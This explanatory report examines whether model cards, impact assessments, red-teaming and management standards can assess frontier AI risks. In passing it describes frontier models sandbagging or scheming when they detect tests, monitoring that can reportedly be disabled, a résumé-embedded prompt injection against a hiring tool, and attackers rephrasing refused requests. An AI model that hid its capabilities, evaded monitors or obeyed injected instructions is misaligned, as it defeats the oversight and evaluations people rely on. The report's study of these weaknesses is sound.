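# Do Compliance Processes Built for Current AI Risks Carry Over to Frontier Model Risks?

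## What are these compliance processes, and what are frontier model risks?

Compliance processes for AI are the routines an organisation uses to check an AI system, record the findings and show them to regulators, customers or the public. Four common ones are the model card, the impact assessment, red-teaming and the certified management system. The people who shaped them for AI mostly had current risks in mind, such as bias, error, privacy loss and offensive output. Since about 2023, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models have also had to judge whether a model poses frontier risks, such as escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems. It is unclear how far the older processes help assess these newer risks.

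### A hiring tool and four ways of checking it

Some employers get more applications than their staff can read, so they buy software that recommends some applicants and passes over the rest. The software may favour one race. US regulators have a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, which flags a position when the tool recommends one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-recommended group. If the tool recommends half of the white applicants, for example, it should recommend at least 40% of the Black applicants. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that researchers applied the rule to 4 million real applications, all screened by one vendor's tool. About 26% of Black applicants had applied for a position where the tool failed the rule for their group. The failure disappeared when the researchers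 pooled all 1,700 postings into a single figure, because opposite patterns in different jobs can cancel out.

Another way to check is to use invented applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave fourteen language models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name, one typical of white Americans and one of Black Americans, and asked for a yes or no to a phone interview. A pair shows a preference only when the two answers differ. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, only the white name got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black name did in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12 percentage points of the total, far more than chance would produce. Nine of the thirteen later models favored the Black name by a statistically significant margin, though two of those nine results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

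A model card records numbers like these. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed releasing a one- to two-page record with every model. They were responding to face-recognition and other systems whose bias was discovered only after the systems had hurt someone. A card has nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Its core is a set of test results broken down by group and by combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues show why the combinations matter with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges saw that the company hired women and Black people, but missed that the women were white secretaries and the Black people were male factory workers. A finished card for the hiring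 tool would name the jobs it is meant for, rule out other uses, such as choosing whom to dismiss, and give recommendation rates by race, by sex and by both together. Given the Stanford result, it should also give them by position. Each card covers only one version of the model, since the next may be biased in the opposite direction.

In an impact assessment, an organization considers a planned use of a system and identifies who it could harm. Canada's federal government has required one for its automated decision systems since April 2019, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77, according to Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. A department that earns 80% of the mitigation points takes 15% off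 its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the project in one of four levels, which determines the safeguards the department must adopt.

The Secretariat has also filled in the form for a hiring tool of its own. Treasury Board Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a pilot, with about 350 candidates, of Knockri, software that transcribes and scores recorded interview answers. The project received three points because the algorithm is secret and four because its training data came from outside. The raw score was 33, which the mitigation answers reduced to 28. That put the project in Level I, "little to no impact", which requires no peer review, no notice and no human in the decision. The officials nonetheless promised that a human adviser would review every candidate and that anyone could ask for an in-person interview instead. Some of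 their answers are generous. They answered "no" when asked whether the system takes in personal information, although its input is recordings of the candidates speaking, and they rated the effect on candidates' economic interests as slight, reasoning that the number of vacancies stays the same.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red-teaming to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with red pieces for the enemy. It follows the practice through Cold War simulations to the US National Security Agency, which in the 1980s had teams play the attacker against its own classified systems. AI companies adopted red-teaming to find harmful output before their users did. The 2023 US executive order on AI, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defines it as structured testing for flaws, and lists "harmful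 or discriminatory outputs" alongside misuse of the system. The term therefore covers both kinds of risk. A red team testing the hiring tool might hide a line in a résumé instructing the software to recommend the applicant, or look for wording that makes it reject older applicants.

There is less agreement on what a finished exercise looks like. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes that it should answer questions such as what system the team attacked, which adversary it had in mind and what would have counted as success. Majumdar and colleagues add that someone has to log, rank and fix each finding, then check that the fix caused no new problem, or the exercise is only for show. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) observes that teams tend to cover risks that are easy to measure, that fit regulatory compliance or that have already caused public controversy. Hiring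 bias meets all three criteria.

The management system standard is the most general of the four and the least tied to any particular model. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, issued ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 for any organisation that provides or uses AI (ISO/IEC, 2023). It requires a policy, assigned roles, risk assessment and treatment, an impact assessment, internal audits, management reviews and correction of problems. The organisation largely decides how to do these things, since the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes". The company ends up with a body of records and, if an outside auditor is satisfied, a certificate.

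Workday (2025), a maker of hiring software, announced such a certificate in June 2025. In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues report, a federal judge in California ruled that the company must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not settle the claims, and it does not contradict the certificate, because the certificate covers how the company runs its processes and the claims are about what happened to applicants. For evidence on outcomes, Workday separately commissioned an outside analysis of one of its tools on its own applicants, which is summarised in Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*.

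### Frontier risks and the Seoul commitments

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Frontier risk is the risk that such a model causes or enables very large harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) lists the dangers that companies' policies name most often: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automation of AI research itself, which could speed up the other dangers. Some policies also include models that copy themselves to other servers or deceive their developers. The policies do not separate frontier risks from current ones perfectly, as two of the twelve that METR compared also list unlawful discrimination.

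Developers can't test for a catastrophe directly, so they use dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model has the ability to cause one. For example, Anthropic ran trials of how much access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, measured how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Such evaluations need good elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do. A hiring audit can test a tool as the employer uses it, but if an evaluator tests a frontier model without good elicitation, a low score may reflect only poor prompts.

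The results feed into a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it assesses frontier risks and what it does when they rise. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are set in advance. When a model reaches one, the company must strengthen its safeguards or make a new decision. METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, proposed the idea in 2023, and a few companies adopted it that autumn. It became an industry norm at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, had signed the same voluntary commitments. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework.

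*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA's copy, 2024) draws freely on the older processes. The signatories promise red-teaming "for severe and novel threats" and public reporting of their models' capabilities, limitations and inappropriate uses, much as a model card does. They also promise to assess risks before deployment, as in an impact assessment, and to assign roles, responsibilities and resources, as in a management system. A less familiar commitment is that each company will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and say beforehand what it will do if it reaches them. In the extreme case, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

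Since the pledge, California has passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Providers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they meet the AI Act by following the EU's Code of Practice, which also requires a framework.

### Why the older processes may not carry over

The hiring tool makes thousands of decisions, so its bias can be measured as a rate. A gap of two percentage points is detectable because there are 24,024 pairs to count. Developers can't measure the risk of a disaster such as a pandemic this way, because a model might make one much more likely and still cause none in a year of use.

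The tool also has a known use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that existing AI risk standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address narrow systems built for a limited task. The first step under these standards is to state what the system is for. People use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so its developer must also consider foreseeable misuse, but Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not examine misuse scenarios systematically.

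The risks also differ in intent. A hiring tool can discriminate without anyone intending it to, but someone who wants help with a weapon is trying to make the model fail. That person can rephrase a refused request a hundred times and may need only one answer. An average error rate, the natural figure to report on a model card, is therefore a poor guide to what they will get. This problem should affect red-teaming least, because red-teamers have always played the adversary.

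The lack of past events is probably the deepest problem. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that older high-risk industries built up their safety practice by learning from accidents. Some frontier harms could be irreversible or global, leaving no chance to apply the lesson. Evaluators therefore have to infer the risk of real harm from a model's performance on tests. That inference can go wrong either way, because the test may miss a skill that matters, or a novice with excellent instructions may still fail at the laboratory bench. Compliance forms can handle missing information badly. Departments answering Canada's questionnaire are instructed to pick the lowest-scoring option whenever they do not know the answer. That may do little damage with a hiring pilot, but for a frontier model the unknown answers are the important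 ones, and the same rule would turn them into a low score. The contrast with current AI risks is still one of degree, since even with millions of real outcomes, the Stanford researchers got opposite answers depending on whether they pooled them.

Finally, an audit assumes that a product behaves the same way in testing as in use. A frontier model may detect that it is being tested. Stelling and colleagues say it could then conceal dangerous capabilities (sandbagging) or get around the restrictions on its deployment (scheming). A low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation could therefore mean either that the model cannot do the task or that it can but did not do so in the test. The older processes did not need to distinguish between these cases.

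### Four outcomes and one test

A company that must assess frontier risks can face one or more of four situations with a process it already runs.

1. It reuses the form. The document keeps its name and its place in the release schedule, and the contents are new. A system card, the version of a model card that covers a whole product, might gain a chapter on biological weapons.
2. It reuses the method. Testers who used to coax a chatbot into slurs apply the same tricks to requests for weapons advice.
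3. It builds a separate process, with its own experts, experiments and thresholds. Trials with novices in biology have no counterpart in a bias audit.
4. The old process takes up effort and yields only paper.

A process belongs to the fourth kind if its result could change a decision on training, release or safeguards. An evaluation that finds no problems and changes nothing still passes this test, provided that a worse result would have delayed the release or brought in stronger safeguards. A questionnaire fails if the launch would go ahead unchanged whatever the answers were. The Canadian assessment passes by design, because a higher score brings heavier duties, though the Knockri answers show how much then depends on who fills in the form. The test is harder to apply to frontier models from outside, because when the result is good, a company that would have acted on a bad one can publish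 the same document as a company that would have ignored it.

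## Do model cards work as reports on dangerous capabilities?

Few people outside a company see how it tests a model, so most depend on what it publishes at release. For frontier models that is usually a model card, which Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes as the main way of disclosing capabilities, limitations and safety tests. The format works well for identifying a model and listing its scores, but poorly for explaining why those scores make the model safe enough to release, because the original card had no place for that explanation. Companies have since lengthened the card and, in Anthropic's case, added a second document. The best recent reports supply most of the missing facts, but their weakest part is still the explanation of how the scores support the release decision.

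### From two pages to two hundred

The first change was to describe whole products. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox et al., 2025) credits Meta with formalizing the system card, on the argument that risk arises in the whole product, including its data, filters and interface. Meta has published 22 system cards for general readers, on topics such as how Facebook and Instagram rank posts. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for long technical reports that include safety tests. Google publishes similar material as model cards, and Microsoft as Transparency Notes. Readers therefore cannot tell much about a document's contents from its label, and the paper warns that the lack of a common structure makes products hard to compare.

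Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, shows why the product matters. Both names refer to one set of weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable 5.1 is open to anyone and has filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 is available to vetted organizations with some of those filters relaxed. A card for the model alone would not distinguish the two. The System Card is about 210 pages long, compared with the one or two pages that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. It has a 31-page section on catastrophic risks and seven pages that cover bias, the original card's main concern, along with political even-handedness and elections.

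A system card still covers only one release. In February 2026 Anthropic published the first of its Risk Reports, which cover all its models together. Its frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires a new report every three to six months. Each report must describe how a catastrophe could happen, the evidence on each model, the safeguards and how well they work, and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and where its practice has departed from what the previous report described. The reports must also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if those models could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

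The August 2026 report disclosed a safeguard failure that probably would not have appeared on a model card. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the programs that screen conversations for help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, traces the gap to an "internal use" flag on the traffic and says roughly 50,000 people were involved. A system card describes the safeguards a company built for a model, but this failure was in how Anthropic ran them, and it affected several models over most of a year.

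Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) highlighted two other disclosures. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, roughly those that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It also revealed that it has a stronger internal model, called Model 2, that it does not plan to release. System cards accompany releases, so Model 2 would not have had one.

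### The original card, filled in for a biological test

Anthropic ran three automated tests on Mythos 5.1 to see whether it could help with known biological weapons. The first consists of two long tasks on planning how to acquire a pathogen. The second is a set of virology questions with images. In the third, the model designs DNA fragments that should assemble into a dangerous virus and get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The table below puts these tests under the nine headings that Mitchell and colleagues proposed.

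| Original heading | Entry for the three biological tests |
|---|---|
| Model details | Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026; same weights as Fable 5.1 |
| Intended use | General-purpose assistant, with fewer biology restrictions for vetted users |
| Factors | Almost nothing: the tests vary the task, not the group of people affected |
| Metrics | Score on each long task; score on the virology questions; number of pathogens, out of ten, for which a design meets all five criteria |
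| Evaluation data | Tasks and questions developed with outside specialists, including the biosecurity group SecureBio |
| Training data | Public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models |
| Quantitative analyses | 0.81 and 0.87 on the long tasks; 0.58 on the questions; one pathogen out of ten |
| Ethical considerations | The model might help someone make a weapon |
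| Caveats and recommendations | A high score on the DNA test may not mean that the design would work biologically |

Most of the model card's headings still work for dangerous capabilities. "Factors" is nearly empty, however, so the card loses the breakdown by group that was the core of the original. The bigger problem is that readers can't tell from the table whether to worry. For example, a score of 0.58 looks mediocre if the reader doesn't know that human experts averaged 0.221 on the same questions.

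The table also leaves out the marks at which Anthropic considers a result notable. These are 0.80 for the long tasks, the expert average for the questions, and all ten pathogens for the DNA test. Mythos 5.1 passed the first two and fell well short of the third. The marks are separate from the capability threshold, which depends on a threat model (an account of who might do the harm and how).

Anthropic has two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In one, a person with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, gets significant help in making and using a known weapon. In the other, a well-resourced team develops a new weapon, with the AI filling the role of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic adds in footnotes to its policy that such a team might have millions of dollars and staff with recent PhDs, and that there might be hundreds of such specialists.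 High scores on questions about known viruses are relevant to the first threat but are weak evidence about the second. Zhang finds that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker implicit or specify them inconsistently, and proposes defining six attributes of the attacker before testing starts, including prior knowledge, money and time.

The original card has no heading for elicitation either. In a test on designing RNA sequences, Anthropic gave the model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, a million tokens (fragments of text) and eight attempts. Such details can change a result substantially. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged in its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that some of its evaluations had lacked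 basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

A reader also needs to know whether the safeguards were on during testing, since a model that refuses weapons tasks will score badly on them regardless of what it knows. Anthropic therefore took several of the Mythos 5.1 results from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which was trained without the usual refusals but still occasionally refused. The card is confusing about which version was tested, because its summary of findings states that every evaluation ran on the final version, while the detailed account two pages later attributes several scores to the earlier one.

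### From score to decision

In 2025 companies mostly left this step out. OpenAI reported four biological tests for its o3 model, which scored close to the maximum on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that its models were just short of being able to give novices meaningful help, without explaining what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests with no human comparison. When outsiders could check how well a company had drawn out a model's abilities, the work was sometimes poor. Other researchers raised the score from 5% to 100% on one set of hacking tests that Meta had used to rule out dangerous skills. The model turned out not to be dangerous, although Meta's results had not been enough to show this.

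Anthropic's September 2026 card is much better. For known weapons, the company assumes that Mythos 5.1 crosses the threshold and applies the matching safeguards, without trying to settle whether it does. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain score, because if the assumption is wrong, the result is some unnecessary restrictions.

Anthropic did have to decide about new weapons, and its evidence is mixed. On the RNA task, the model scored above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants, and one of its eight attempts beat the best of them at predicting how sequences would perform. In another exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team outscored one of the two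 specialist teams on every measure.

The experts who used the model to plan attacks were less impressed. Those in biology gave its help a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights on a par with a world-leading expert's. Reviewers found that it rarely produced new ideas, accepted weak plans and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace scarce specialists and so fell below the threshold.

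A reader can follow this argument and disagree with it, which was hard to do with most of the 2025 reports. The crop exercise is the most awkward result for Anthropic, because the threshold is about replacing specialists and the generalists came close to matching the specialists. But the exercise was small and concerned a defense rather than a weapon. The card doesn't specify any combination of results that would have led to the opposite conclusion. Anthropic had set marks in advance for the automated tests, and the model passed most of them, but it based its conclusion on the experts' impressions.

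Companies can also change a threshold. Anthropic reworded this one on May 26, 2026, two weeks before it released Mythos 5, and said the change was meant to track the threat better. thezvi worries that the new wording covers only one route to a new weapon, the replacement of scarce experts. More generally, thezvi expects companies to follow their own sense of the danger when it conflicts with the wording of a threshold, whether that means more caution or less. Mythos 5.1 fits that description, since Anthropic placed it below the threshold but still restricted its use in biology more than it had for weaker models.

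The Risk Reports go beyond describing what a model can do and estimate how likely a disaster is. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report put the chance that a given threat actor tries to develop an unprecedented weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The overall estimates that thezvi quotes, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, are ten times higher, which would fit about ten actors. thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of use, and adds that a risk of 1 in 50 per decade would be very serious anyway. The estimate may well be wrong, but because the report gives its inputs, critics can identify the ones they dispute.

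The link between a score and a decision is clearest for AI research. Anthropic's CoBench test measures how often a model can diagnose problems that the company's staff have already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%, so readers know in advance what result would be worrying. The February report had been weaker on this subject. METR (2026) reviewed it and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this.

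Some model cards refer back to earlier assessments instead of making the case again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model does not exceed the company's most capable one. This approach saves a lot of work and is reasonable if the assessment of the stronger model was sound. But it does not establish whether the safeguards are adequate, since a weaker model with looser safeguards could pose more risk.

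### Before and after safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that companies should report separately what a model can do without safeguards and how well the safeguards hold. They demonstrated this on four models. Since they had no access to versions without safeguards, they measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

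OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 got 70–75% of the questions right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and the other three with fewer than 15%. Reporting only knowledge would have hidden the difference between GPT-4o and o1, while reporting only refusals would have hidden how much more o1 knew than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Bowen and colleagues stress that their cut-offs, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, are arbitrary, so the exercise illustrates a method and does not rate the models.

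At the time, OpenAI had reported both kinds of result for o1. Anthropic had reported only the first kind for Claude 3.5, and Google only the second for Gemini 1.5. Anthropic's September 2026 card addresses the complaint for cybersecurity by covering both the model's abilities and attempts to get around its safeguards. For biology, the card gives detailed results from tests without safeguards, but it refers readers to the Risk Report for why the safeguards keep the remaining risk low. Readers who want both the results and that explanation have to read two documents with different dates, one of them 186 pages long.

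STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, covers much of what the original headings leave out. Developers who follow it explain how each test relates to a threat, how they built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how people performed on it and how the results informed their conclusions. By this standard, the September card does well on the link to threats and on the RNA test, but it is less detailed elsewhere. It gives no human score for the long virology tasks, and readers must go to earlier cards for the details of all three tests for known weapons.

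Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. The index covers much more than dangerous capabilities. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for instance, records which of seven methods, such as crawling the web or buying licenses, Anthropic used to acquire its training data. A developer could therefore raise its score considerably without explaining why its biological tests justify a release.

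### Late, missing and outdated reports

Some developers publish no such tests. Bowen and colleagues found no safety evaluation for R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and only basic ones for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. Both developers let anyone download the weights, which makes the gap more serious. As Zhang points out, a developer can't recall weights once people have them, so testing after release comes too late to change the decision to release them.

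Other reports come out after the product. OpenAI launched Deep Research, which runs on o3, with a "medium" risk rating and a promise to publish a system card later. Anthropic scheduled its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work for shortly after the model's launch. A company's staff may have the findings in time to inform the release decision even when the report is late. But outsiders get no chance to object before the release, and by the time they can check the company's reasoning, people are already using the model.

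A model card published at launch can still go out of date within days. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 appeared on June 9 and described safeguards against using the models to develop other frontier models. Anthropic at first hid from users when these safeguards were active. AI researchers objected, and the company apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff", as Fortune (2026) reports. On June 11 it changed how the safeguards worked and revised the card to match. A changelog at the front of the card records the revision, but anyone who read only the launch-day version has an outdated description of the safeguards.

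Risk Reports have a longer delay because Anthropic's policy allows up to 30 days between the date a report covers and its publication. The August report, published on August 14, covered the period up to July 15, before the release of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic fills such gaps with its system cards, which must explain whether each new model changes the overall assessment. The policy also requires a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analyzed.

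### What companies hold back

Companies have a good reason to withhold some details, which would help an attacker. The blog rud.is (2026) gives an example from the August Risk Report, in which Anthropic disclosed that its monitoring does not cover all use of its models as agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. Anthropic removed the specifics from the public version to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. rud.is calls this reasonable, though still a gap in transparency, and that seems right. A public list of blind spots would help a person or a model trying to avoid detection, and other readers can take the weakness into account without it.

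Besides security, Anthropic allows itself to remove material for legal compliance, privacy and the protection of trade secrets, and it promises to mark each removal. Anthropic (2025) had already cited commercial sensitivity as a reason for removing text from its pilot risk report, though it let an internal team and METR read the missing text and comment on whether it should be public. Removals matter more when a conclusion depends on the missing material. In the September card, Anthropic rules out a doubling in the pace of its AI research partly on the basis of internal measurements, but it removed many of these from the public Risk Report, so most readers have to take the conclusion on trust.

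The security argument is much weaker for the facts missing from the original card. Anthropic published the number of attempts, the human scores and the model version for its RNA test without giving anyone instructions for building a weapon. A developer could also publish the test result that would make it delay a release. This would not help anyone build a weapon either, though it would put the developer under pressure to keep its word.

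## Can impact assessments cover rare catastrophes and deliberate misuse?

A model card describes an existing model, but an impact assessment should come earlier, while the organization can still change its plans. That timing would suit frontier models, because a developer who finds a dangerous capability after training already has a dangerous model to guard. But the assessments that governments and standards bodies wrote for AI start with a system's purpose and the people it affects, which doesn't help much in estimating the chance of a biological attack. Developers and researchers mostly use other methods for frontier risks. These methods handle attackers and rare events better, but they leave out some useful practices from the older assessments.

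### Three assessments that start from a use

The Government of Canada (2025) requires its impact assessment for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, such as whether someone gets a benefit. The official who fills in the questionnaire therefore knows what the system helps decide, and about whom. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat divides the 169 risk points among six areas: the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15), the decision (8), the impact (52) and the data (55). A score of up to 25% of the maximum puts a project in Level I, up to 50% in Level II, up to 75% in Level III, and anything higher in Level IV.

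The department that runs employment insurance completed one form in Treasury Board Secretariat's format. About 300,000 claims a year need review in case the benefit should change. The department trained a model to predict whether each benefit would go up, go down or stay the same, so that staff could close the unchanged cases and concentrate on the rest. Its officials could name the worst case, in which the model would close the claim of someone owed more money. They also knew that the model was right about unchanged claims 90% of the time, and that claimants could challenge the result.

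The officials used an older, shorter version of the form, and the project scored 30 points and was rated Level I. Eighteen of those points came from questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information. The questions about effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment added one point each.

The form suits this project well, but the officials filled in parts of it carelessly. They pasted the same paragraph about reducing the backlog into six answers, including their reasons for rating the effects on rights and on equality as slight. They consulted five internal offices and nobody outside the federal government.

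Under the current weights, severe harm alone cannot take a project even to Level III, which would be a problem when assessing any system that could cause a catastrophe. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question, and no points anywhere else, would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is Level II ("moderate impact"). No real system would score zero in the other five areas.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* lists what the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment must contain. The duty falls on certain users of high-risk systems: public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that assess creditworthiness or insurance risk. A city government that bought the hiring tool would describe its recruitment process, how long and how often it planned to use the tool, and which groups of applicants were likely to be affected. It would also list the specific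 risks to those groups, how staff would oversee the tool, and what they would do if something went wrong, including how applicants could complain. It would then send the results to the national regulator. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) describes the exercise as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting a template. The duty does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply, where one failure could hurt many people, but other duties in the Act do cover those systems.

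The assessment was due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed it to December 2027, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) confirms. The amendment, published on EUR-Lex, also lets organizations include relevant parts of their data protection assessments. This saves work but focuses the assessment even more on people whose data the organization already holds.

ISO/IEC 42001 formally requires a wider impact assessment, covering foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and consequences for societies as well as for individuals and groups. The organization still assesses a particular system in the setting where people will use it, and it chooses its own method. It also has to determine its role, such as producer, provider or customer. Ziosi and colleagues point out that frontier AI blurs these roles, since companies such as Google are both producers and providers, and a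 customer can train a model further and reuse it in another sector.

### Why intended use is the wrong starting point

A developer could truthfully complete the EU's assessment for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, and still learn very little about how likely an attack is or how to prevent it. The developer would have to describe the process in which people will use the model, which could be almost anything, the period of use, which has no clear end, and the affected group, which is everyone. The assessment also covers complaints procedures and human oversight, but a complaints procedure will not stop a pandemic, and human oversight gives no protection when the person in charge is the attacker.

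Under the EU AI Act, whether a system counts as high-risk can depend on its intended purpose, but users decide what a general-purpose system is for, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. The European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines therefore look at how the provider presents the product. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its purpose, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026). This approach is reasonable for hiring or credit scoring, where a provider can choose to support a use or rule it out. It does much less to prevent weapons misuse, because attackers will ignore any ban on weapons work in a developer's terms of use.

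Listing affected people also stops being useful for a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic. Ziosi and colleagues cite a standard, IEEE 7010-2020, that considers many people besides a product's users. For self-driving cars, its list includes pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. Each group has a distinct interest that a developer can ask about. The victims of an engineered pandemic would mostly be people who had never used the model or met anyone who had, and they would have nothing in common that a developer could record on a form.

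The older assessments partly address misuse. Canada's current questionnaire covers the risk that someone exploits the system, and ISO/IEC 42001 mentions foreseeable misuse by name. But assessors may have difficulty working out what to write. According to Ziosi and colleagues, methods for anticipating misuse of frontier models are still immature, because what a model can do depends on the prompts, tools and surrounding software. They also warn that companies may game the definitions that sort systems into risk classes, and that a general-purpose system does not fit neatly into one class.

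### Capability added after the review

Even a good assessment can go out of date while the model stays the same. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this happens.

One way to make a model more capable is to spend more computing power on each answer. Researchers used a new technique for this to get a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to perform on a par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Another way is to build a system around the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. In the autumn of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system for misuse around Anthropic's Claude Code. A third way is to combine the model with something its developer does not have, such as a government's secret list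 of software flaws or data on enhanced pathogens. The developer cannot test that combination without the government's help.

Canadian departments must update their assessments when a system's functionality or scope changes, and EU users must do so when their earlier answers no longer hold. These rules work when the organization responsible for the assessment makes the change or at least hears about it. With a frontier model, outsiders can make such a change without telling the developer. Building the changed system costs little compared with training a model, and anyone can copy the method once it is published.

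Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers estimate what an attacker with a given budget could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for the absolute limit of its abilities. They also suggest that developers retest released models as new techniques appear, and that companies building much more capable systems on someone else's model assess those systems themselves. One objection is that the underlying model still sets the limit, since Big Sleep used a model at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept that reviewing models remains necessary, but reply that as ordinary models improve, more people can do something dangerous with them. Most of the group work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if other companies took on some of the responsibility, but their examples are still persuasive.

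### A million deaths in a five-by-five grid

Organizations commonly rank possible harms by scoring each one on a grid, from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for severity, then multiplying the two scores. Suppose a likelihood of 1 means less than a 1% chance per year, 4 means 50–90%, and 5 means more than 90%. For severity, 2 is a minor harm, 4 is a single death, and 5 is several deaths or more. The three harms below are invented.

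| Harm | Chance per year | Likelihood | Severity | Grid score | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone start a pandemic that kills a million people | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| A chatbot gives customers wrong advice about refunds | Almost certain | 5 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Bad medical advice kills one person | 60% | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.6 |

The pandemic comes last, with half the score of the refund advice, even though a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a million deaths averages 100 deaths a year. The problem is at the edges of the grid, where five deaths and a million deaths both get a 5 for severity. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them would still put the pandemic below the refund advice, with 6 against 7.

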